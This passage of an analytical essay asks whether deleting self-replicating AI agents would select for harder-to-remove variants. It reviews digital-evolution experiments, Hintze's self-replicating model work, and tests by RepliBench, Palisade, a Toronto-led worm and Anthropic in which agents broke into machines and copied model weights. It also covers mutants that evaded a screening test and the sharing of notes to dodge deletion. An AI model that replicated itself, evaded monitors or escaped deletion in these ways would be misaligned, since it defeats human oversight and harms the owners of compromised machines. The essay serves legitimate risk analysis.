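Containment doesn't require resistance to carry a fitness disadvantage, and some disadvantages even weaken the case for containment. If resistant cells reproduce slowly, competition has less growth to suppress, so the threshold rises. The threshold falls if crowding harms resistant cells more than it harms sensitive ones.

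The cancer researcher Robert Gatenby and his colleagues have tried a related approach, called adaptive therapy, on patients. In a trial in Florida, men with advanced prostate cancer took the drug abiraterone until PSA, a blood marker of the tumour, had fallen by half. They then stopped until their PSA returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 of these men with 16 who took the drug continuously. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the continuous group. Median survival was 58.5 months in the adaptive group and 31.3 months in the continuous group. The adaptive group spent 46% of the time off the drug.

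These differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The researchers used hospital records to find a comparison group of men who had chosen standard treatment, so the two groups could have differed in health or in how closely doctors watched them. Critics also questioned how the researchers had analysed and reported earlier results. *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) defended the work.

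Larger trials had already tested a simpler version, in which men took breaks from hormone treatment on a fixed schedule. According to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*, the breaks made little or no difference to the cancer. Gatenby's group blames the trials' designs. One trial began with eight months of continuous treatment, which nearly wiped out the sensitive cells in the group's simulations. This explanation is plausible, but the group proposed it after the results were known. ANZadapt, a randomized trial comparing adaptive with continuous treatment, should be a fairer test. The cancer research group ANZUP lists it as in follow-up.

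Adaptive therapy also depends on frequent measurement. Doctors in the Florida trial saw their patients every four to six weeks. Police who left careless traffickers in business to hold back careful ones would need to know roughly how many careful ones there were and to accept the harm the careless ones did.

### Why combined treatments help, and when they fail

Two drugs that work in different ways are harder to resist than one, because a microbe needs a separate mutation for each. Suppose that in the population that stays level at 10,000 for 100 generations, resistance to each drug arises once in 100,000 births, and either drug alone can stop mutants resistant only to the other from increasing. Adding the second drug then lowers the chance of a lasting resistant line from 63% to about 0.1%. Most of the remaining risk comes from microbes that inherit one mutation and then acquire the other.

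Combination therapy for HIV is the best-known success. Day and Read write that when patients take their drugs reliably, the therapy can apparently stop all viral replication, so resistance doesn't emerge. Combining drugs may also make containment safer, because sensitive cells produce fully resistant ones less often.

The advantage disappears if a single change defeats both drugs, and the chance in the example would return to 63%. The advantage also shrinks if the drugs don't reach the same places. Where only one is present, microbes can become resistant to it, multiply and then face the second drug separately, much as the intermediate band on Baym's plate let bacteria become resistant one step at a time. Missed doses create similar gaps in time. Sometimes doctors have no suitable second drug, or the patient can't safely take both.

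Police combined measures in a similar way when they closed the drug market AlphaBay while secretly running Hansa, where many AlphaBay users went. Dealers needed a different precaution against each measure, and moving to Hansa put them at greater risk from the police running it. If police had closed the two markets a year apart, dealers would have had time to adjust to each closure separately.

### When suppression selects for resistance

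Suppression spreads resistance only if some members of the population withstand it better than others and pass that ability on. The risk is greatest when many individuals remain exposed for many generations, when one small change is enough to protect them, or when susceptible competitors had been holding the resistant ones back.

The kind of resistance that evolves depends on how pressure is applied. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes experiments that gave bacteria short, very strong doses with time to regrow in between. This favoured bacteria that were better at surviving a dose without growing during it, and in one experiment 40 evolved strains were 1,000 to 10,000 times better at this than their ancestors. Occasional crackdowns might similarly favour groups that can go quiet for a while, and these groups could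 be wrongly recorded as dead in Price's data.

Suppression does not select for resistance if it removes members regardless of their traits, or if the differences between them aren't heritable. Even when it does select for resistance, the population dies out if its hardiest members are removed faster than they replicate, unless a hardier variant appears in time. Such a variant is less likely to appear in time if the population starts small, declines quickly, or needs several changes at once to become hardier.

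These conditions are harder to meet if resistance can come from outside. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from other species, so a small population may become resistant without a mutation of its own. Militants can likewise get advice from outside, such as the tips for avoiding drones found in Timbuktu.

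## Experiments with programs that evolve

People write nearly all the changes in malware, so its history is poor evidence on whether software can evolve on its own to become harder to remove. Since about 1990, researchers have tested this more directly with small programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computer time. Researchers can set the error rate, record every program's ancestors and repeat the experiment, none of which is possible with traffickers.

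### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. He wrote one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each copy got short turns on the processor. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner.

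Ray deliberately made the copying unreliable. The system flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the original program's copies contained an error.

One such error could produce a parasite by altering a marker inside the program. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and left its copying routine out of its offspring. Tierra lets a program run its neighbours' instructions but not overwrite them, so the short offspring reproduced by using a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce. Most parasites then had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered.

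Some hosts became resistant to parasites. Programs of 79 instructions came to dominate certain runs, and the 45-instruction parasite soon died out when Ray put it among them. He later found a 51-instruction parasite that could live on these hosts, although 14 others of the same length could not. Other hosts took over the processor time of any parasite that used their code, and drove the parasites to extinction. These changes came from copying errors and from programs mixing pieces of one another's code, not from Ray's design or from learning.

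Two communities died out from too many copying errors after their programs grew about ten times longer while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. At that rate, a program of 1,000 instructions would average between 0.4 and 1 copying error per offspring, and few offspring would work.

Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. He warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could be hard to eradicate, because their code would keep changing. But he also thought they might not evolve much, since almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. He had designed Tierra's 32-instruction language to tolerate such changes, so the fact that its programs evolved easily doesn't mean ordinary software would.

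### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, lets programs earn resources by performing logic operations on numbers. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida to study how parasites affect the evolution of their hosts. A host could reproduce by performing any of nine operations. A parasite could infect a host only by performing the same operation, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could therefore escape by switching to an operation that nearby parasites didn't perform.

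The hardest operation evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them, although the reward for it was no greater than for the easy ones. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts shifted towards simpler operations, but these were still more complex than those of hosts that had evolved without parasites.

Zaman and colleagues found that hosts became most complex when their parasites kept evolving too, less complex when the parasites were prevented from evolving, and least complex when there were no parasites. Individual parasites often performed four or five operations, including some that hosts had abandoned, so a host could not escape by going back to an old operation. By analogy, a police force that adds new methods without dropping its old ones would close off easy escapes, but it would also favour more elaborate ones.

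The hosts also became better at changing. Mutations that switched a host from one operation to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. Zaman and colleagues had fixed the mutation rate, so the increase came from a larger share of mutations that helped hosts escape the parasites.

These results support the strong claim that pressure can improve what it fails to eliminate. But the conditions strongly favoured evolution, with up to 14,400 hosts in a population, about one mutation for every four copies at the start, and thousands of generations. The parasites also depended on living hosts, so they could never gain by wiping them out, whereas a defender would hope to wipe out a botnet.

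### Mutants that passed a test by not copying themselves

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a stranger result that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, got while studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster so he could study their robustness separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and kept the others.

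Copying speeds held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always gave the programs the same input numbers. Mutants had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers, which let them pass the test. In the main population, they then copied themselves faster than their parents.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main population. This helped, but speeds kept rising because programs evolved that only sometimes performed the operations that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. The system tested only mutants, so one that passed could make exact copies that were never tested. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

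Selection can therefore produce concealment in programs that have no intent to conceal. Mutations changed how the programs responded to the inputs, and the test deleted the fast copiers whose speed showed during testing. Any screening that deletes what it catches will favour whatever it misses, provided that the difference is heritable. Screening is easiest to evade when test conditions differ consistently from normal ones, as they did in Ofria's first version.

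This case is only an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose the best from 90 submissions, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often screening fails this way. The programs also did not become harder to remove, since Ofria could have deleted the whole population at any time. A language model that behaves differently under test might do so because of something it learned in training, and this case provides no evidence about that.

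### How a language model could reproduce

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a model could reproduce. The methods differ in what the offspring inherits and where any variation comes from.

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
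|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Train a new model from an inherited program | The text of the program | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy the weights and alter some | Slightly changed weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
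| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Days of computing | Copies the program well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights, then train the copy further | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | One short training run | Not tested |

Other researchers had already shown that AI agents can copy their own weight files, so Hintze did not repeat this. He tested the second and third methods with models of roughly 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the fourth with a small commercial model.

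### Small models rebuilt from a program

In Hintze's second method, a model writes out a program in response to a fixed prompt. The program runs in a sealed computing environment, where it builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program. The program's text works like a genome. The new model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes copying mistakes that the next generation can inherit.

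Hintze followed the first lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the offspring were exact copies. The other 17 all had errors that stopped them from reproducing. One error changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the environment could not find it.

He then added about a thousand characters of comments, which a computer copies but does not run. In one offspring, "ever" became "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the mistake. Errors could therefore pass down a lineage, but only where they did no damage.

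To give selection something useful to work on, Hintze moved settings such as the model's size and learning speed into 48 short lines where an error would change a setting slightly without breaking the program. Like Ray, he had to design code that tolerated mistakes before it would evolve much. He started with a deliberately poor copier and gave each of 100 models the same computing budget. The number of offspring was

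offspring = (*B* − *C*) / *R*, rounded down

Here *B* is the budget of 40 trillion calculations, *C* is the number a model used in its own training, and *R* is the number used for each offspring, 1 trillion. The original model used 15.6 trillion in training, which left enough for 24 offspring, but only two were exact copies. One mutation raised the number used in training to 18.5 trillion and cut the number of offspring to 21, but 12 of these were exact copies. A second mutation lowered the number used in training to 14.5 trillion, and 21 of that model's 25 offspring were exact copies.

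Both mutations spread through the whole population. In 16 generations the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. In an earlier experiment, Hintze had instead chosen parents by how few resources they used in training. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

He also followed three single lineages that carried extra material. In one, he selected for success at a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics processor. This worked because he built in a mechanism that varied the instructions for the game while leaving most of the program alone. A second lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of them, and the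 model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

In these experiments, the programs lost abilities that selection didn't maintain. If defenders kept deleting the copies that were easiest to find, an evolving population might get better at hiding while losing skills that didn't help it hide. This would resemble the tradeoff that trafficking groups make for secrecy.

### Selection against mutation

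Hintze's third method skips the training. The model writes a program that copies the model's weights and randomly changes a few of them. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, using the same block-catching game. Average scores among working models rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. Meanwhile, the share of models that still worked fell, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out.

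Twelve other populations at that rate stopped changing. In each, a mutation had led the models to write two characters that turned the instruction for altering the weights into a comment, so their offspring were exact copies. These models took over because none of their offspring had a harmful mutation.

Selection often favors lower mutation rates in this way. According to *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008), which also used digital organisms, most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a population adapts fastest at some intermediate rate. Parents with lower mutation rates have more working offspring now, even if their descendants will later need the variation. Living organisms never copy their genes perfectly, so their mutation rates stay above zero, but software's can reach zero.

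Hintze tried to prevent this by barring any model identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 further populations died out, some because harmful mutations piled up and others because too few offspring differed from their parents. The rule resembles having a defender who can recognize and delete every exact copy, and here it eliminated the populations without hardening them. But these models were tiny and fragile, and Hintze leaves open whether someone could design a model that varies safely.

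### The cost of teaching a real model's offspring

For the fourth method, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights. It was too small to work out how to write a program that reproduces it, so he trained it to write one. The program collects a large sample of the parent's writing and trains a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the parent.

After about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of sampling and training, the offspring produced mostly working copies of the program, but its knowledge was much poorer than its parent's. On seven standard tests, it beat guessing by about a third as much as its parent did. For example, on a four-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the offspring would score 37% if its parent scored 61%.

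Producing this weak copy took about two days on a rented professional processor, at $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that an offspring trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows, although his best-fitting curve for the standard tests levels off at around 41%. The two-thirds figure may refer to a different measure, such as his factual questions. Training 100 offspring on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer card.

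Hintze concludes that evolving a population this way is currently infeasible. That is true for a hobbyist, but a company could use many processors at once. At his rental prices, a generation of 100 offspring would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. The loss of knowledge is a harder problem. Hintze expects each generation to lose more, but he has not tested this because he measured only the first generation of offspring in detail.

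A small model also can't easily avoid these drawbacks by writing a better program. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tried, and two freely available ones with 27 and 31 billion weights, wrote programs whose offspring also reproduced. None of the 18 models that he ran on his own computers did. The smallest model that succeeded is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

### Exact copies and new variants

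A capable AI system would probably spread by copying its weight file, because this takes few resources and loses no information. But copying alone creates no new variants for selection to act on. In the previous section's rescue formula, a mutation rate of zero makes the chance of a new resistant variant zero. If every copy is exact, defenders could keep a population steady indefinitely without the growing risk of resistance described there.

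Selection could still act on initial differences, for instance if people had released several models or set up the copies in different ways. The copies that were easiest to find would disappear first, like the careless trafficking groups described in the opening section, but no copy would become stealthier than the stealthiest of the originals. Copies' behavior could also change without any change to their weights, for example through notes passed between AI agents.

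Hintze's fifth method could produce new variants with less computing than teaching requires. Each copy would inherit its parent's weights and a training text, alter the text, and train further on it. It would keep most of what its parent knew and could pass on what it learned. Hintze knows of published systems that do parts of this, but none that also inherits, varies and selects the training text.

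He is more worried about very small models in the near term. They take little compute to rebuild in every generation, and he thinks selecting one to exploit a security weakness is feasible. It would probably be good at little else.

His experiments also had no equivalent of Avida's parasites, which kept changing in response to their hosts. Selection for exact copying might be weaker if defenders kept adapting, because a lineage that never varied would be vulnerable once defenders learned to recognize it. Avida's hosts evolved to change more readily when they faced parasites, but they could not turn off mutation.

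## Replicating AI agents and the dispute over suppressing them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by running programs. In laboratory tests, agents have broken into poorly protected computers, set up language models on them and attacked more computers from there. Nobody has publicly reported a population of agents spreading this way outside a test. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, warned in October 2026 that small models might be months away from being able to do this. It also stressed that no fully autonomous self-replicating AI existed yet, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*.

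Any claim about how a replicating AI population would respond to deletion is therefore a prediction, though the tests help show which of its assumptions already hold.

### What the replication tests measured

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four jobs: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its owner's systems, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. Its 86 tasks test these jobs separately. Black and colleagues found that leading models succeeded at many parts and were improving rapidly, but posed no credible threat of replicating. AISI adds that the models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. It cautions that a model could pass every part and still fail to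 combine them.

Later tests covered the whole sequence. In one by Palisade Research, a security laboratory, agents had to break into another computer, install the necessary software, copy a model's weights there and start a working replica (The Decoder, *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*). The researchers told the agents which machines to attack but not how. A Toronto-led group released a worm in an isolated network for 15 seven-day runs (Help Net Security, *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, 2026). Anthropic used a small simulated network (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*). In the table, an open model is one whose weights anyone can download.

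| | Palisade | Toronto-led group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Three weakly defended computers | 33 machines with known flaws | Eight simulated devices with some protections removed |
| Model running the attack | Leading commercial and open models | A small open model | GLM-5.2, a very large open model |
| Model installed on the target | Qwen, an open model | The same small model, if the machine could run it | Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model |
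| Result | 81% success for Anthropic's models, up from 6% a year earlier | 20.4 machines reached on average | All eight machines in four of five trials, seven in the other |

Palisade's 81% figure measures how often Anthropic's models could break in and start a different model, Qwen, rather than copy themselves. Palisade used Qwen because commercial models such as Claude can't access their own weights. OpenAI's models reached 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Agents built on Qwen did copy their own weights, and one of them left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in a single run.

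The Toronto-led worm came closest to supporting itself, because its model ran on computers the worm had taken over and needed no commercial provider. Only 44% of its attempts worked, but many copies were trying at once. If the attempts had been independent, five tries at the same machine would have had about a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet in a week the worm took over an average of only 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70%. There were probably some machines that no copy could take over, as one would expect when all the copies run the same model. Help Net Security reports that this model had particular trouble with certain kinds of system.

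### Anthropic's forecast and its critics

Anthropic's post, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating Without Access to a Datacenter*, is about malware that would spread a model's weights and run them on infected devices. None of the models Anthropic tested could do this alone. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it had to work from a separate server. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, but small models made mistakes when they had to carry out every step in order. AISI had warned about this problem.

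To see how a model would run on cheap hardware, Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran Google's Gemma 4 model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a page of text would take more than 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that at the boxes' speed, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Qwen would need 28 to 51 hours.

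Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" even at the fastest of these speeds. Two million is roughly the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up mostly of Android devices. But the copies would work in parallel, so the spread would take far less calendar time than that total suggests. If their number doubled every four days, one copy would become two million in 12 weeks, provided nothing stopped them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate of "a doubling time of days".

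At that rate, defenders would have to delete about 16% of the copies each day to keep the number level. Palisade's simulator, which extrapolates from the test results, produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling the number every 53 minutes. Defenders would then have to delete half of all copies every 53 minutes, whereas police waited about five months between the two waves of booter takedowns. Palisade calls the simulated growth rate an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weakly defended targets. In practice, an agent would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it.

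Anthropic projected from past improvements in general ability that a model with about 30 billion weights could be capable of replicating by the end of 2026. Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) notes that the researchers regard the index behind this projection as only a rough guide, and that Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people see open ones as dangerous. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post and said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* quotes him and Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks the possibility deserves attention but says nobody yet knows how likely it is.

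Michael Bailey, who studied the Mirai worm, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. But he told Engadget that the flaw used in Anthropic's network test was trivial and that the test did not show full propagation. He thinks a real AI botnet would probably install a small program on most devices and send it instructions from the machines running the model. That would take far fewer resources than copying the model to every device, but it would also give defenders fewer and more valuable targets, because the small programs would be useless without those machines.

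### Notes for the next copy

Anthropic also tested whether copies could learn from their predecessors. Successive instances of Qwen had to set up a model, and each left notes for the next. Infobae reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from the notes.

This is a simple form of learning rather than selection, because the experiment did not delete the worse performers or let the better ones multiply. It is also inheritance, because later copies start with what earlier ones discovered. The range of 61% to 84% doesn't show whether performance kept climbing or jumped once and then varied. The notes helped with installing a model, which is a different skill from avoiding deletion.

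Expert advice was less useful. Small models did no better when Anthropic let them consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, apparently because they didn't know what to ask. The Casablanca bombers had similar trouble using al-Qaeda's training material. Notes from a predecessor that had attempted the same job may have been easier to use because they already covered the relevant difficulties.

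Bailey regards the notes as the closest Anthropic came to showing a worm that changes its own behaviour. He thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do this properly, which Anthropic didn't attempt. That requirement seems too strict. The Toronto-led worm rewrote a list of blocked addresses in its own code without anyone telling it to. When some of its copies crashed, the parent found the fault, removed it and tried again. Neither change required retraining, and later copies could inherit either one if they carried the edited code.

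Text can also spread between agents that are not copies of one another. Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues used a simple evolutionary algorithm to develop what they call "mind viruses", ideas that one agent passes to the next. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* reports that some survived in shared files after the researchers wiped the agents' working memory. The successful versions drifted towards the same few themes, including consciousness and persistence, whatever idea the researchers started with. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers set up the evolution themselves and did not report such texts evolving unaided, but the study shows that selection can act on what models read and write while their weights stay fixed.

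### Bred or feral

The dispute about what natural selection would do to AI goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to natural selection, and that it will give AI systems the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation and the pursuit of dominance and resources. He was writing mainly about products in a market, so his argument doesn't depend on any AI escaping or copying itself.

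The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry replied that this isn't natural selection in the usual sense. In their abstract, reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they compare AI development to the domestication of animals, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. But they accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim, that very capable AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

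In an April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does. They argue that containing an evolving AI imperfectly would weaken the containment, as wide use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Unless control is completely effective, they write, it "will select for the capability to circumvent the control".

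Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes this passage and agrees with it. He thinks some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately, but he objects that today's AI is nowhere near that point. One of the paper's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies a coding agent, tests the new version and adds it to an archive from which it picks future parents. Boudry replies that people wrote the tests, so they still decide which agents reproduce.

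Müller and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that anyone can copy and modify open models and that some users will want models that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry says this is still breeding, with many breeders, some of them bad. He may be right to call it breeding, but who does the selecting hardly matters to the question of suppression. If criminals keep only the versions that avoid deletion, defenders will face the same hardened software as if nobody had chosen. People wrote nearly all the variation in malware, and defenders still had to contend with it.

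The two sides also disagree about whether breeding stays safe as AI becomes more capable. Müller and colleagues argue that farm animals are safe to breed because farmers select traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which does affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents in the replication tests could run commands on other people's computers.

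Boudry expects a long contest after an escape. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks defenders, helped by well-behaved AI systems, would improve their tools before a feral population could take over. He allows an exception for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, but considers this very implausible.

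The malware record supports his forecast only in part. Suppression has rarely hardened malware and has often led to stalemate, but unlike the Toronto-led worm, which sometimes managed it, those programs could not work out how to get past an unfamiliar defence. The comparison with parasites is more doubtful. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but this favours restraint only if the replicator depends on what it harms. AI running on stolen computers does depend on people to some extent, for now, because it needs somebody to keep the electricity on.

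In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a shorter letter that Boudry sent to the journal, and they don't discuss this forecast. They argue that breeding can go wrong because developers judge an AI by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The digital organisms that passed Charles Ofria's screening by not copying themselves are a small example. Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive systems gain influence over people, which could help the systems acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

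On timing, Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's results and earlier work in which models copied themselves without being explicitly asked to. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that the abilities make an ecosystem setting possible. That is a fair reading of the tests, though neither side has evidence about how long the transition would take. The title of their reply describes the threat as too grave to leave to intuition, yet one of their arguments is that they and Hendrycks share an intuition that governments should act immediately. Their stronger argument is that governments should not wait for certainty if the worst outcome is the collapse of society. Boudry doesn't oppose precautions, and he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents outright.

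### Whether the conditions for selection hold

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose replacing the argument over labels with a check for five properties of an AI system: the ability to create new instances, persistence of traits from one instance to the next, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to outside resources. With small changes, the same list can be used to test the claim that suppression would harden a replicating population.

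Copying is the condition closest to being met. Open models can copy their own weights onto weakly defended machines, although the models most reliable at this need powerful hardware. Copying is also where AI differs most from the human networks, because a copied model doesn't need to be recruited or trained. But copying alone only replaces losses, without making the new copies harder to catch.

The argument is weaker on heritable variation. Selection cannot act on exact copies of a weight file, so variation would have to come from elsewhere, such as the notes and edited code described above. Rana and Singh mention a recent system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. Variation might also exist from the start. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's view that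 a realistic worst case would be a mixed swarm of different models using different methods. Selection could quickly change the proportion of each model in such a swarm, but the stealthiest model would not become stealthier unless its copies also changed.

Even if copies vary, deletion selects among them only if it removes some kinds more often than others. Enforcement against human networks was often uneven in this way, but it did not favour skill. Colombian and American agencies brought down the largest and most conspicuous trafficking organizations, and drone strikes killed al-Qaeda's most experienced men. Defenders of computer networks would probably also find the busiest copies first. Tom's Hardware notes that a model spread over many devices would generate a lot of traffic and be very easy to detect. Selection would then favour copies that communicate less and do less, which would be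 harder to find but also less dangerous.

A copy's survival might also have little to do with its traits. Conficker lasted for years on machines whose owners never cleaned them. If a copy survives because it landed on a television box that nobody updates, its descendants inherit no advantage on other machines. Anthropic's proposed defences likewise act on the device, whatever is running on it. One is for internet providers to notify customers of an infection and restrict their connection until they deal with it, which Engadget reports worked well against Mirai. Another is a ban on easily guessed default passwords, which Britain already has for household devices. These measures would still favour copies that could get in some other way, if any existed.

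At 28 to 150 hours per copy, a lineage on television boxes could go through about 60 to 310 generations a year. Trafficking and militant groups take years to produce successors, so they change mostly by learning. Even the slowest replicator would reach 100 generations in under two years. By generation 100, the steady population in the evolutionary rescue example had probably become resistant. However, that example assumed a mutation rate, and nobody knows how often a copied agent would produce a useful, heritable change.

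A lack of spare computing power would limit how replicating agents could change. Anthropic estimates that two million television boxes would provide about as much computing power for running models as 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor used in data centres. That could be enough to pass on notes, but not to train new models. Hintze's least compute-intensive attempt at teaching a new model used about two billion tokens. A model running at the speed of Anthropic's 15 boxes would take more than 160 years to write that many, though the model Hintze used was much smaller and would run faster. A population confined to poor hardware could therefore vary its notes and code but hardly its weights. However, Anthropic suggests that replicators might get into data centres.

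The number of free machines also determines whether deleting careless copies helps the careful ones. It doesn't when machines are plentiful, because the copies aren't competing for them. When machines are scarce, each deletion frees one for a copy that defenders have missed, an effect that biologists see in bacteria and call competitive release. Securing vulnerable devices avoids this because it removes the machine as well as the copy. Similarly, in the Mexican study, halving recruitment had a larger effect than doubling arrests.

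The conditions hold unevenly. Even where all of them hold, Müller and colleagues go too far in saying that anything less than complete control will fail. They are right that selection for evasion begins as soon as deletion is unequal and the differences are heritable, but the population may die out before it benefits. Suppose 10,000 copies double every four days, and defenders delete 60% of them after each doubling. The defenders miss 40% each time, yet the population shrinks by a fifth every four days and falls below one copy in under six months. Smallpox, which Boudry mentions as the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

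The danger is greatest when control stops the population from growing but doesn't shrink it, because the chance of a resistant variant keeps rising. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". If that means tolerating a large, stable population of them, evolutionary theory gives more reason to avoid this policy than any other, unless the copies can't vary.

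### Learning and sharing without selection

A population of AI agents could become harder to remove even if no copy passed on a mutation and deletion was random. One copy would only have to work out why others were disappearing and tell the rest. Evidence from human groups is much stronger for this kind of learning than for selection. The IRA's leaders saw that interrogation was breaking their members and ordered a move to cells. Advice from Yemen on avoiding drones reached fighters in Mali before they had much need of it.

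AI agents might share lessons more effectively than people do. Al-Qaeda's leaders wrote good security rules but could not get their men to follow them, partly because the rules inconvenienced each man personally. A copy of an AI agent has no obvious reason to find following a note inconvenient. But Anthropic's models still failed between 16% and 39% of the time when they had notes to guide them. A brief warning was also enough to protect agents against mind viruses, which spread as text, and a copy that had learned to be suspicious might ignore useful notes too.

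Sharing also makes secrecy harder to maintain, because every message between copies gives defenders something to detect. The Cali organization's records helped the police who captured them, and defenders who obtained a shared file of lessons would likewise learn what the copies had and hadn't noticed. Defenders might also be able to add false notes to the file and mislead the copies that read it.

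Notes work best when the writer knows what went wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, an instance that failed could still leave a record for its successor. A copy that defenders delete without warning can't record what gave it away, so the surviving notes would contain the habits of copies that had not yet been caught, whether or not those habits had protected them. Cali's leaders got around this problem after Operation Green Ice by having lawyers study court cases to learn in detail how the police had caught their people. Security companies often publish similar accounts of their botnet takedowns, and an agent that can read security advisories, as the Toronto-led worm did, could read those too.
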